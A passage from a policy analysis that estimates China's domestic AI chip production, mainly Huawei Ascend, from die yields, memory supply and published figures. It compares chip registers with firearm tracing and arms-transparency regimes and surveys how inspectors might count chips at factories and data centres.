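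In BIS's view, Chinese makers probably did need a licence, which complicates the idea that they fall outside export controls because they never need one. If Ascend chips are subject to US export rules, a sale from one Chinese company to another might count as an "in-country transfer" under the Chip Security Act. The chips are outside the scheme because Washington cannot make Huawei take part, even though US law does not clearly exempt them.

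Commerce's first announcement of the guidance called using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" a violation, but the department soon replaced this with a warning about the risks. The guidance itself has changed little since it was issued. In May 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted guidance on general prohibition 10*, a page in a database of technology rules, still listed it as adopted and showed no later event.

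The ITI's condition on unauthorised manufacture depends on permission from the state where the work took place, so an Ascend chip made in China with Beijing's approval would not count as unauthorised. BIS asks whether the United States gave permission, so it can presume the same chip illegal even if China considers it legitimate.

The guidance also gives users a reason not to disclose their chips. A data-centre company in Malaysia that listed its Ascend chips in a register that US officials could see would give them evidence against itself, much as an unlicensed gunsmith in Ghana would by numbering his guns. The risk is greater for companies that also buy American chips, because they could lose their export privileges. BIS already promises not to pursue people who obtain a chip solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing. A similar promise to owners who declare their chips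 would make them less reluctant to register, but BIS might worry that it would also make Ascend chips easier to sell.

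## Estimating how many unregistered chips exist

Without a shared register, outsiders must estimate how many AI chips Huawei and other Chinese companies have made. These estimates can be better than police estimates of privately made firearms, because the number of guns recovered does not show how many exist. Every AI chip needs logic dies and memory, and only a few factories can make either, so analysts who know roughly what those factories produce can work out how many chips could exist.

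### The limit set by logic dies

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures most of the logic dies for Huawei's newer Ascend chips. To turn a number of wafers into a number of chips, an analyst first needs to know how many whole dies fit on a wafer. A standard approximation is:

gross dies per wafer ≈ πr²/S − 2πr/√(2S)

Here r is the radius of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, estimated by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. The wafers are 300 mm across, so r is 150 mm. Epoch AI puts each logic die in the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, at about 400 mm², so the formula gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143 dies per wafer.

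Many of these dies will not work. If defects fall at random on the wafer with an average density D, the share of dies of area S with no defects is e^(−DS). A 400 mm² die covers 4 cm², so at 0.2 defects per cm² the average die has 0.8 defects and 45% of dies have none. Outsiders do not know SMIC's defect density, so the table compares two assumed values.

| | 0.2 defects per cm² | 0.5 defects per cm² |
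|---|---|---|
| Whole dies per wafer | 143 | 143 |
| Share that work | 45% | 13.5% |
| Working dies per wafer | 64 | 19 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 32 | 9.7 |
| Chips per year from 20,000 wafers a month | 7.7 million | 2.3 million |

The figure of 20,000 wafers comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It is the most that the analysis's baseline scenario allots to Ascend dies. Epoch AI works through an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips function, which implies about 0.26 defects per cm², towards the better end of the range.

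Die size strongly affects the estimate because yield falls exponentially as die area grows. The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. The same wafers would give about 2.6 million 910Cs a year at the lower defect density and about 350,000 at the higher. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950 for this reason.

Some chips fail during packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 80% survive, which would lower the limit to between 1.9 and 6.2 million. But manufacturers can sometimes switch off the damaged part of a die and sell the rest, which could raise the limit.

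The supply of wafers is also uncertain. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's total capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so Huawei could triple its share if SMIC turned away all its other work. Huawei is also adding two dedicated factories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, although it is unclear who owns them. An estimate based only on SMIC's production would omit these factories' output.

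Production time also affects the count. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, so most chips completed in 2026 would come from wafers started between about May 2025 and April 2026, when SMIC had less capacity than it has now.

### The limit set by memory

Epoch AI instead estimated how many Ascend chips Huawei could equip with memory in 2026, with a median of about 1.5 million.

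| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

The 910C figure starts from the stockpile of about 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies acquired before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million of these in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. Epoch AI assumes 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, reached Huawei.

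A 910C uses eight of these stacks, and the older 910B uses four. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs from late 2024 to the end of 2025. If a fifth of the packages failed, making these chips used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough to assemble 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

This result is sensitive to its inputs because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei had received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the same calculation would leave enough for only 150,000 chips. At 90%, it would leave enough for 410,000.

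The other 150,000 910Cs depend on smuggled HBM. Epoch AI took the published revenue of two Samsung memory distributors that have allegedly supplied China, treated anything above the usual level as smuggled HBM, and converted it into gigabytes at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. It estimates that the HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough HBM in the stockpile for those 150,000 chips. This method, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative, accounts for about 230,000 units, or 15% of the total, including the 80,000 950DTs in the table.

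The largest figure in the table comes from Huawei's shipping plan, not from a memory calculation. According to RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, two insiders said in March 2026 that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs that year. Epoch AI used this target after judging that CXMT made enough suitable memory to support hundreds of thousands of the chips. Half of the estimate therefore depends on Huawei carrying out its plan.

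Epoch AI also notes that its total closely matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units. Both figures may be based on the same plans, so the match is weaker support than it looks.

### Why the lower limit decides

Each Huawei chip needs both dies and memory, so the scarcer component limits how many Huawei can make. If SMIC can supply dies for 2.3 million chips but there is only enough memory for 1.5 million, Huawei can make only 1.5 million.

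Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both think memory is the scarcer component. The wafer calculation supports them, but only if SMIC's yields are reasonably good. Making Epoch AI's whole mix of chips from new wafers would take about 74,000 wafers a year at 0.2 defects per cm², compared with 240,000 in the baseline. At 0.5 defects per cm², it would take about 400,000, mostly because the 910C's dies are so large. The wafer and memory limits are equal at roughly 0.4 defects per cm². Above that defect density, Huawei would need dies already in stock to reach 1.5 million.

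Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of export controls and used them through 2024 and 2025. They also estimate that it had enough dies for about 1.18 million chips in 2025 but enough memory for only 805,000. Dies keep well, so Huawei could store the surplus and package it when more memory arrived.

Stored dies make yearly estimates less reliable. Suppose Huawei has stored a million 910C dies. With four million HBM stacks, it could turn them into almost half a million chips, after some losses, without SMIC starting any more wafers. Analysts tracking SMIC's current production would see nothing unusual. Four million stacks is a lot to smuggle, but it is only slightly more than half of what Samsung shipped in one month in 2024.

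Estimates based on a production limit can be misleading, as Patel and colleagues' own forecast shows. In September 2025 they calculated that Huawei had enough logic capacity for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but that Chinese HBM would suffice for only 250,000 to 300,000. Huawei shipped 572,000 Ascend chips in the first half of 2026 alone, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

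Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000 950DTs is close to the forecast of Chinese HBM, so that forecast was not obviously wrong. The gap between 300,000 and 1.5 million comes from other sources of memory. Patel and colleagues assumed no smuggling and expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. They also thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei designed the 950PR to use it.

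### Chips that HBM accounts would miss

The 950PR is meant for prefill, the stage when a language model reads the prompt before answering. Prefill needs a lot of calculation for each piece of data, so slow memory matters less there than when the model writes its answer. Huawei can keep its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has two and a half times the memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI infers that the 950PR's memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, because its bandwidth is half that of the 910C and a purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. The inference is reasonable but not certain. Tom's Hardware, however, describes the memory Huawei announced for its new chips as Huawei's own kind of HBM, made with CXMT.

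If Epoch AI is right, half of the Ascend chips made in 2026 contain no HBM. An official who added up every HBM stack that China made, bought or smuggled, and divided by the number in each chip, would count only about 750,000 of the roughly 1.5 million chips. Tracking LPDDR would not easily fill the gap, because memory makers sell it for many other products. Logic dies are a better basis for a count, since every Ascend chip needs them, whatever memory it uses.

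If a reporting rule covered "high-bandwidth memory" without a technical definition, Huawei could call the 950PR's memory whatever suited it.

### Comparing the published estimates

Published figures for Ascend output differ widely, partly because some are for dies and others are for packaged chips. Production also differs from shipments, because a chip finished in December may not reach a customer until the next year. Officials tend to give the most Huawei could make, which may be more than it actually makes.

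In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that people familiar with Huawei's plans expected it to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including some already in stock (*Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, carried by Gulf News). The figure looks close to Epoch AI's 1.5 million, but it is easy to misread because it counts dies rather than chips. The same people expected 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a newer chip with four, which would use all 1.6 million dies and yield only 700,000 chips.

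Bloomberg's sources put Huawei's 2025 production at up to 1 million dies and about 300,000 910Cs, which use two dies each. If the remaining 400,000 dies went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have made about 700,000 chips altogether. Patel and colleagues estimated a similar total, 805,000, but they thought 653,000 of those were 910Cs, more than twice as many as Bloomberg's sources reported. The two estimates therefore imply very different amounts of computing power, despite their similar chip counts.

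US officials have given both the lowest and the highest figures. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). The Wire China reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the same figure in testimony that June. By December, officials reportedly expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites reporting that this estimate contributed to the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

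A low estimate makes export controls look effective, while a high one strengthens the case for relaxing them. Neither official figure came with a published calculation, so both deserve less weight than estimates readers can check.

| Who estimated | Period | What they counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | Chips Huawei could make | At most 200,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2025 | Dies, including stock | Up to 1 million |
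| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | Chips shipped | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Chips produced | 800,000 |
| IDC | 2025 | Chips shipped in China | 812,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2026 | Dies, including stock | Up to 1.6 million |
| US officials | 2026 | 910Cs Huawei could make | "A few million" |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Chips produced | 1.5 million |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Chips shipped in China | 572,000 |

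IDC's figure for 2025, reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), is within 2% of the other two analysts' figures. The three figures may not be fully independent, since Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, but all are about four times Kessler's maximum. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had used 800,000 chips as a "very aggressive" assumption for 2025, which was twice the highest public estimate it knew of but turned out to be about right.

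### Is 1.5 million still plausible for 2026?

To reach 1.5 million chips for 2026, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. This is possible, because insiders cited by RTHK expected full shipments of the 950PR to begin only in the second half. But shipments had grown more slowly before then, from about 500,000 in the second half of 2025, going by IDC's figures, to around 570,000 in the first half of 2026.

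The first-half figure also fits poorly with Epoch AI's product mix. If Huawei shipped few 950PRs before July, most of the 572,000 chips must have been older models, but Epoch AI allows for only 430,000 910Cs in the whole year. Huawei may have delivered the 950PR earlier than expected, or sold chips it had finished in 2025. It may also have had more HBM than Epoch AI assumes.

Revenue offers another rough check. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. If the average price stayed the same, this 60% increase would correspond to about 1.3 million chips. The real number could be lower, since the price of the 950PR reportedly rose about 20%, or higher, since Huawei reserves some chips for its own cloud business.

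Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that production could not meet demand even within China, according to *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. Huawei also cut the planned size of its next large computing system from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts attributed to limited production capacity and HBM supply. On this evidence, a figure between 1.1 and 1.5 million seems more likely than one well above Epoch AI's median.

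### Chinese makers other than Huawei

A count of Huawei's chips would cover only about half of China's domestic production. IDC found that Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI accelerator cards in 2025, including 812,000 from Huawei. T-Head, Alibaba's chip design arm, shipped about 265,000. Cambricon and Kunlunxin, which belongs to Baidu, shipped about 116,000 each. Several smaller companies shipped the rest.

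In the first half of 2026, T-Head had 7% of the Chinese market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. IDC's totals imply a market of about 2 million units, so these four together shipped roughly 380,000 chips. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that accelerators other than graphics processors reached 1.016 million units in that half-year, most of them from Chinese manufacturers.

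Analysts have published much less about how companies such as T-Head and Cambricon obtain dies and memory than about how Huawei does. These companies compete with Huawei for both, so their output can't simply be added to a limit that already assumes Huawei takes most of the supply. Epoch AI, for example, assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026. If T-Head or Cambricon obtained a larger share, they would make more chips and Huawei would make fewer, so the number of unregistered chips in China would change little.

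IDC's figures also call for caution. IDC puts Nvidia's shipments in China at 678,000 chips for the first half of 2026. But Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying the company's share there had dropped to zero, and reports that the H200 had not shipped. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless IDC counts chips that Nvidia sold earlier or that reached China by other routes. If IDC's figure for a US-listed company can differ this much from the company's own account, its figures for Chinese companies that publish less could also be very inaccurate.

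### From chips to computing power

A simple count of different chips is a poor measure of their combined computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, units equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI compares how many calculations each chip can perform per second in FP8, an 8-bit number format. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion and an Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion, so each 950 counts as roughly half an H100.

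The 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in the 16-bit format instead. Tom's Hardware gives about 300,000 trillion calculations per second for a system of 384 910Cs, or 781 trillion each. The H100 manages 989 trillion in that format, which makes a 910C worth about 0.79 of an H100. The whole 2026 mix then comes to:

(1,070,000 × 0.505) + (430,000 × 0.79) ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

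By this measure, the older 910C has more computing power per chip than the newer 950. It makes up 29% of the units but 39% of the computing power. An analyst who had the right number of chips but the wrong mix would therefore get the total computing power wrong.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to about 23 million H100s. It estimates that Huawei will produce a quarter as many chips, with less than 4% as much total computing power. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty range, that figure reaches only 6%. The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar estimate of 4% for 2026, assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips.

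These on-paper figures leave out memory, the connections between chips and software quality, where Epoch AI considers Huawei far behind Nvidia. They therefore probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform, although its very large systems make up for some of the weakness.

### What a 10% error would hide

An estimate within 10% of the truth would be very good by the standards of this field. For Huawei's 2026 output, 10% is 150,000 chips, or about 88,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips would fill about 390 of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, or 18 of the 8,192-chip systems it planned to ship late in the year.

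An error of 88,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.4% of Nvidia's output for the year, so it barely affects a comparison between China's production and Nvidia's. But it is too large for a government trying to determine whether anyone could train a leading AI model in secret. Training one takes tens of thousands of chips, so the missing 150,000 could be enough for more than one such project.

Errors also add up from year to year. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024. With their figure for 2025 and Epoch AI's for 2026, the three-year total is about 2.8 million, before subtracting chips that owners have scrapped. If every year's estimate were 10% too low, outsiders would be unaware of about 280,000 chips or more. Random errors would partly cancel out, but a hidden factory or an unknown source of memory would make every estimate too low.

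The real uncertainty is much larger than 10%. Changing the assumed defect density from 0.2 to 0.5 per cm² cuts the logic limit by 70%, and the smuggling figures could be wrong by more than that. Inspectors with access to factory records could replace some of these assumptions with counts. But even with an exact production total, they would not know whether the chips were spread among hundreds of ordinary customers or installed together in one undeclared building.

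## Where the comparison between firearms and chips holds and fails

Outsiders can estimate Huawei's chip output much better than they can estimate the number of home-made guns. This and several other differences affect how far experience with ghost guns applies to AI chips.

The comparison is an inference from separate evidence on firearms and chips. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on AI risk, argues in its notes on a draft treaty that governments could monitor chip production, but those notes do not mention firearms. Research on privately made firearms deals with workshops, printers and gun parts.

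| | Privately made firearm | Domestic AI chip | Are they alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Unknown number, in most regions | A few companies and factories | No |
| Workshop | Forge, garage or bedroom | Large plant, usually known to analysts | No |
| Tools | Printers and hand tools with many other uses | Specialised machines from few suppliers | No |
| Maker's position | Hobbyist, gunsmith or criminal | Company with its government's approval | No |
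| One missing item | Can kill someone | Makes almost no difference | No |
| Uncontrolled parts | Sometimes enough for a whole gun | Perhaps the memory | Partly |
| Entry in a shared register | None | None | Yes |

### Makers, tools and parts

Nobody knows how many people make guns privately, whereas IDC tracks only 11 Chinese suppliers of AI chips. The global industry is similarly concentrated. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. A government that wanted records from every important chipmaker would therefore have only a few companies to approach.

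Investigators tracing chips can start by asking at a known factory, whereas police looking for a home gunsmith often have neither a name nor an address. But outsiders can know where a factory is without knowing whom it makes chips for, as happened with the TSMC dies in Huawei's chips.

The tools differ just as much. A 3D printer is a household product, and most owners will never print a gun part. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the EUV lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on chips, and it can keep track of every customer. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes stricter limits on chipmaking machines than on chips, because a chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones. Gun laws cannot easily copy this approach, because printers have many other uses.

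The comparison works better for parts. The most common printed gun needs only printed parts and items from a hardware store, but its maker usually depends on industry for ammunition. *The growing and multifaceted global threat* (Small Arms Survey, Instituto Sou da Paz and UNIDIR, 2024) notes that private makers tend to choose a calibre whose factory-made cartridges they can buy locally. Some people reload spent cartridges, and others are trying to develop printed ammunition, so this dependence may weaken.

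Modern logic dies, unlike some parts for homemade guns, can't be bought in a hardware store. Memory is a partial exception if Huawei's 950PR does use the kind found in phones. In that case, an inspector who tracked only HBM would miss the 950PR, much as a law that covers only gun frames misses a pipe used to make a gun.

### Who the maker is

The government has power over private gunmakers, whether they obey the law or hide from the police. If officers find an illegal workshop, they can seize the printers and charge the owner. But Huawei works with its government's approval, and no foreign authority can search its offices in China. Other states can restrict what they sell to Huawei, but they need the company's consent or Beijing's to see its records.

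The maker's own government also has different interests in the two cases. Most governments want to know who is making untraceable guns on their territory, and other governments usually want them to know too. Beijing can probably find out how many chips Huawei has made, but it withholds the number because a rival could use it, for instance to judge how well export controls are working. Better forensic science would help governments trace guns but would do little to persuade Beijing to disclose the number of chips.

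### How much one missing item matters

A single unrecorded gun can kill someone, as the assassination of Shinzo Abe showed, but training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips. Small errors that would be serious in a register of guns can therefore be tolerable in a register of chips, provided that the missing chips are not all in the same place.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide, unlike a pistol, which fits in a drawer. At the density of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, 20,000 chips would fill more than 800 racks and need power and cooling.

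An unregistered AI chip is less likely than a home-made gun to be discovered through its use. Police usually learn of a home-made gun because somebody fires, carries or sells it. An AI chip can run for years without leaving the building, and the people who use it over a network never see it. If authorities waited for unregistered chips to turn up, as police do with home-made guns, they would therefore find very few.

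Gaps in gun records also matter for much longer than gaps in chip records. Small Arms Survey's *Across Conflict Zones* (2014) examined 560 types of small-calibre ammunition found in seven countries and territories since 2010, and more than half dated from the Cold War. Guns, too, can remain usable for decades. Unregistered chips made in 2026 will still work in the mid-2030s, but newer chips will probably have made them much less important. A government that began registering new chips today could cover most of the useful stock within several years, even if it never found the old ones.

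### Weapons from state factories

The main weakness of the ghost-gun comparison is that a typical ghost gun has no record to share, while Huawei presumably has records of its chips but keeps them private. A better comparison is a weapon made in a state factory by a government that does not answer trace requests.

Iranian rifle ammunition in Africa is a well-documented example of a state product that outsiders could not trace. *The Distribution of Iranian Ammunition in Africa* (2012), by Conflict Armament Research, a British group that investigates weapons in war zones, draws on six years of fieldwork. Investigators kept finding cartridges they could not attribute to any country. Most ammunition in Soviet calibres carries a two- or three-digit factory code, but these cartridges showed only the calibre and year, and sometimes a lot number identifying the production batch. The boxes did not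 name the manufacturer either.

Hennessy (2013), in *Iranian Ammunition Surfaces in African Conflicts*, reports that the breakthrough in tracing cartridges of unknown origin came in 2010, when Nigerian security forces intercepted a shipment at a wharf in Lagos. Investigators could then compare the cartridges with ammunition from shipments known to be Iranian. The packaging matched, including green plastic bags and unusually tall wooden boxes with rope handles. A small downward tick on the stamped 7 helped link two types of cartridge found in different countries. The investigators eventually documented 14 cases, ten of them involving illicit markets, in nine African countries.

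The lot numbers are the closest parallel with chips. A factory has little reason to stamp a lot number on its products unless it keeps a record of each lot, so Iran's state manufacturer could probably have said when it made a batch and perhaps who first received it. Anyone without those records could learn neither from the number. An outsider who reads the serial number on an Ascend chip has the same problem, but at least knows who made the chip.

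Identifying the country also left most of the ammunition's route unexplained. Conflict Armament Research found clear evidence of direct illicit supply by Iran in only one case. It concluded that the ammunition reached illicit markets mainly through African governments, which lost it, had it stolen or deliberately armed civilians and rebels with it. With Iran's delivery records, investigators might have learned which government received each batch and begun their enquiries there.

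The parallel has limits. The ITI does not cover ammunition, so Iran had not promised under it to mark these cartridges. A lot number also covers a whole batch, whereas a chip's serial number identifies a single chip, so chip records should be more useful than ammunition records if their owner ever shares them.

### What a government's answer is worth

Investigators in Libya had much more success tracing Pakistani ammunition. In early 2012, Small Arms Survey researchers found crates of cartridges that Pakistan had made in 1981. They stood out because most ammunition of that calibre in Libya came from Belgium, and the packaging named the Qatari armed forces as the intended recipient. When UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya asked about the cartridges, Pakistan confirmed that its state factories had shipped several million rounds to Qatar in 1981 and 1982. This was strong evidence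 that Qatar had later sent some of them to Libya, in breach of a written promise to Pakistan.

Pakistan's answer was still useful after 30 years because the cartridges were marked and someone had kept the sales records. In the Iranian case, investigators spent years trying to establish the country of origin, the starting point of a normal trace.

Other states have produced unmarked ammunition. The Survey found unmarked cartridges in six of the seven countries and territories it studied. Packaging suggested that Ethiopia made some of them, but the Survey could not conclusively identify who made the rest. According to the Small Arms Defense Journal, Ethiopia's Homicho factory has made cartridges without any stamped markings in at least three calibres. The factory supplied the armed forces of Ethiopia, Sudan, South Sudan and Somalia, among others.

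States can also remove marks that another factory applied. *Following the Thread* (Leff and LeBrun, 2014) describes a project that traced weapons in Sudan and South Sudan. When it began in 2011, its investigators saw very few weapons with deliberately erased marks. By 2013, after they had published numerous reports on Sudan's arming of southern rebels, they found more and more rebel weapons with the serial numbers and factory marks ground off. Several defectors said the marks were already gone when Sudanese security officers handed the weapons over.

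The timing suggests that Sudanese officers started removing the marks because tracing had begun to embarrass them, although the defectors' accounts do not prove this. Chip registers could provoke a similar reaction. Huawei's own software reports the serial numbers of its chips, so if foreign inspectors started using those numbers to show where the chips had gone, the company could change what the software displays without physically removing any marks.

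Many governments reply to requests about weapons. Of the 100 states that reported on the PoA in 2024, 21 had data on international trace requests. According to UNODA, these states reported a total of 1,740 requests for 2022 and 2023, of which 82% received a response and 62% led to a successful trace. UNODA attributes the high success rate mainly to Jamaica and Burkina Faso. The other 79 states may well have had worse results, since a country that does not count its requests is probably less organised about pursuing them.

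These figures are still encouraging for chips, because they show that governments will open some records to foreigners when they have agreed on a procedure. But most requests about guns concern crime, and a government gives up little by helping to solve a crime abroad. A request about Ascend chips would concern a strategic industry, so China might refuse a question about ten thousand chips in its own data centres even if it answered one about ten stolen chips.

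### National production in the UN Register

A trace request also requires an item to trace, and few foreigners will ever obtain a chip that stays in China. States have faced a similar problem with tanks and aircraft that never leave the country that builds them. They share information about such weapons mainly through the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in 1991.

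Each year, the Assembly asks states to report their exports and imports of seven categories of major weapons, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships. Reporting is voluntary, but every transfer involves two states that could report it. If one country reports exporting 50 tanks to a neighbour and the neighbour reports importing 40, anyone can see the discrepancy and ask about it.

Exporters' and importers' reports often don't match. IPS's *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014) found that states had reported exporting 760 battle tanks in 2012 but importing only 446, so at least 314 of the exported tanks had no matching import report. Paul Holtom, a researcher at Coventry University, explained that exporters are generally more willing to report than importers, so most of the gap probably comes from missing import reports rather than false figures. Without the exporters'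 reports, outsiders would not have known from the Register that those tanks had been transferred.

A second reporter can expose an omission only if it files a report. Wezeman and Wezeman, in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, compared the US report for 2022 with other public sources. The United States had listed 44 combat aircraft but left out at least 17 more, 12 of which went to Qatar. Qatar filed no report for that year, so the researchers found the omission through other published reports that mentioned the deliveries.

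The request to report is weaker for weapons that a state buys from its own factories. UNODA lists procurement through national production among the "additional background information" that states may provide. The latest resolution, adopted on 1 December 2025, still calls on states "in a position to do so" to provide this information voluntarily, as quoted in UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026). Wezeman and Wezeman read this phrase as a weaker commitment than the request for exports and imports.

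Very few states accept the invitation. Of the 70 that reported for 2022, four included national production and 12 included their military holdings, meaning the weapons their forces already had. UNODA counted 69 reports the following year. Five states (less than 3% of the UN's 193 members) covered national production, and 15 covered holdings. Total participation rose to 75 states in 2025, still well below the 110 or more that reported each year in the early 2000s.

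According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, a group of government experts argued in 2019 that countries that make their own weapons should meet the same standard of transparency as countries that import them. Their argument is sound, because a neighbour has as much reason to worry about 100 home-built tanks as about 100 imported ones. Under the present system, the imported tanks could appear in two states' reports, while the home-built ones will probably appear in none.

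The numbers may be low partly because states that make their own arms have more to lose by reporting. An importer reveals little by reporting a purchase, since the exporter may disclose the sale anyway. A state that builds its own tanks may be the only one that knows the exact number, and it cannot make that number secret again after publishing it.

### Why home production has no independent witness

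The same problem would affect a chip register based on trade. If a US company sells 10,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia, officials could compare the seller's export records with Malaysia's import records. If Huawei sells 10,000 chips to a data centre in China, the seller and buyer both have records, but both answer to the Chinese government. If their records matched, an outsider could not tell whether the figures were true or the government had told both companies what to report.

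Figures for holdings offer a partial check. Suppose a country reports 500 tanks at the start of the year and 560 at the end, with 20 imported, none exported and 10 scrapped. Its factories must have supplied 50, even if it doesn't report production. But the same government supplies most of these numbers, and if it left 30 new tanks out of both its production and its holdings, the totals would still balance. Reporting holdings makes a false account harder to maintain, because the figures must remain consistent from year to year, but only a count by somebody else can show that they are true.

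For some of Huawei's chips, the records of foreign suppliers such as TSMC and Samsung could substitute for a second party's report. This check gets weaker as Huawei replaces foreign parts with dies from SMIC and memory from CXMT. A fully Chinese chip might be numbered as carefully as the 910C, but no company outside China would have a record of its main components.

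## Counting chips at the factory and at the data centre

When Huawei sells chips to a Chinese data centre, nobody outside China has an independent record of the sale. Inspectors could create one by counting chips in factories or in data centres. They could also check their totals against supplies of the machines and parts that chipmakers need.

Three proposals work through how inspectors might count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists dozens of methods and rates the feasibility of each. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that a developer can spread the training of one large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*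 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. A less ambitious agreement could borrow the treaty's rules for counting chips.

All three need the Chinese government's consent to count chips inside China, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Their views on feasibility are therefore mostly about whether inspectors could count the chips if both governments let them in.

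| Entry point | Declaration | Checkers | Access needed | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Wafers started, working dies, scrap, finished packages | Inspectors, with cameras | Production lines and test records | Undeclared factories, false yields |
| Scarce inputs | Machines, memory, packaging capacity | Suppliers' governments, inspectors | Sales and service records | Inputs with many uses, old stockpiles |
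| Installation | Type, number and location of chips | Inspectors at the data centre | Server halls, gates, power meters | Chips in storage or undeclared buildings |
| Existing stock | Everything owned on the starting date | National authorities, then foreign inspectors | Past sales records, site visits | Chips that owners omit and nobody finds |

### The factory

A factory account starts with blank wafers. By the earlier figures for Huawei's Ascend 950, 1,000 wafers hold about 143,000 whole dies. If 45% of them work, there are roughly 64,000 good dies and 79,000 rejects. The good dies can make 32,000 packages at two dies each, and if 80% survive packaging, 25,600 finished chips leave the plant. Inspectors could compare the wafers with purchase records, the good dies with test results, and the finished chips with a list of serial numbers.

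Yield is the easiest figure to falsify. If the factory reported 57,000 good dies instead of 64,000, its declared yield would be an ordinary-looking 40%. The other 7,000 dies would be enough for about 2,800 finished chips. The forecast discussed earlier allotted at most 240,000 wafers a year to Ascend dies. At that volume, understating yield by the same five percentage points would hide about 670,000 chips a year, provided Huawei could find memory for them.

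Inspectors would therefore have to account for the rejects too. Under the draft treaty, a defective chip counts as a working one until officials certify that it has been destroyed. This rule covers AI chips, and it would make sense to extend it to dies that fail before packaging, since some of those are still usable.

Scher and Thiergart rate inspection and continuous monitoring of factories as highly feasible, and think governments could set both up in less than a year. Fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors would audit inventories, interview staff, install cameras and check that each plant's capacity matches its declaration. But a "high" rating means only that there is no major technical obstacle. They assume political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks, and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

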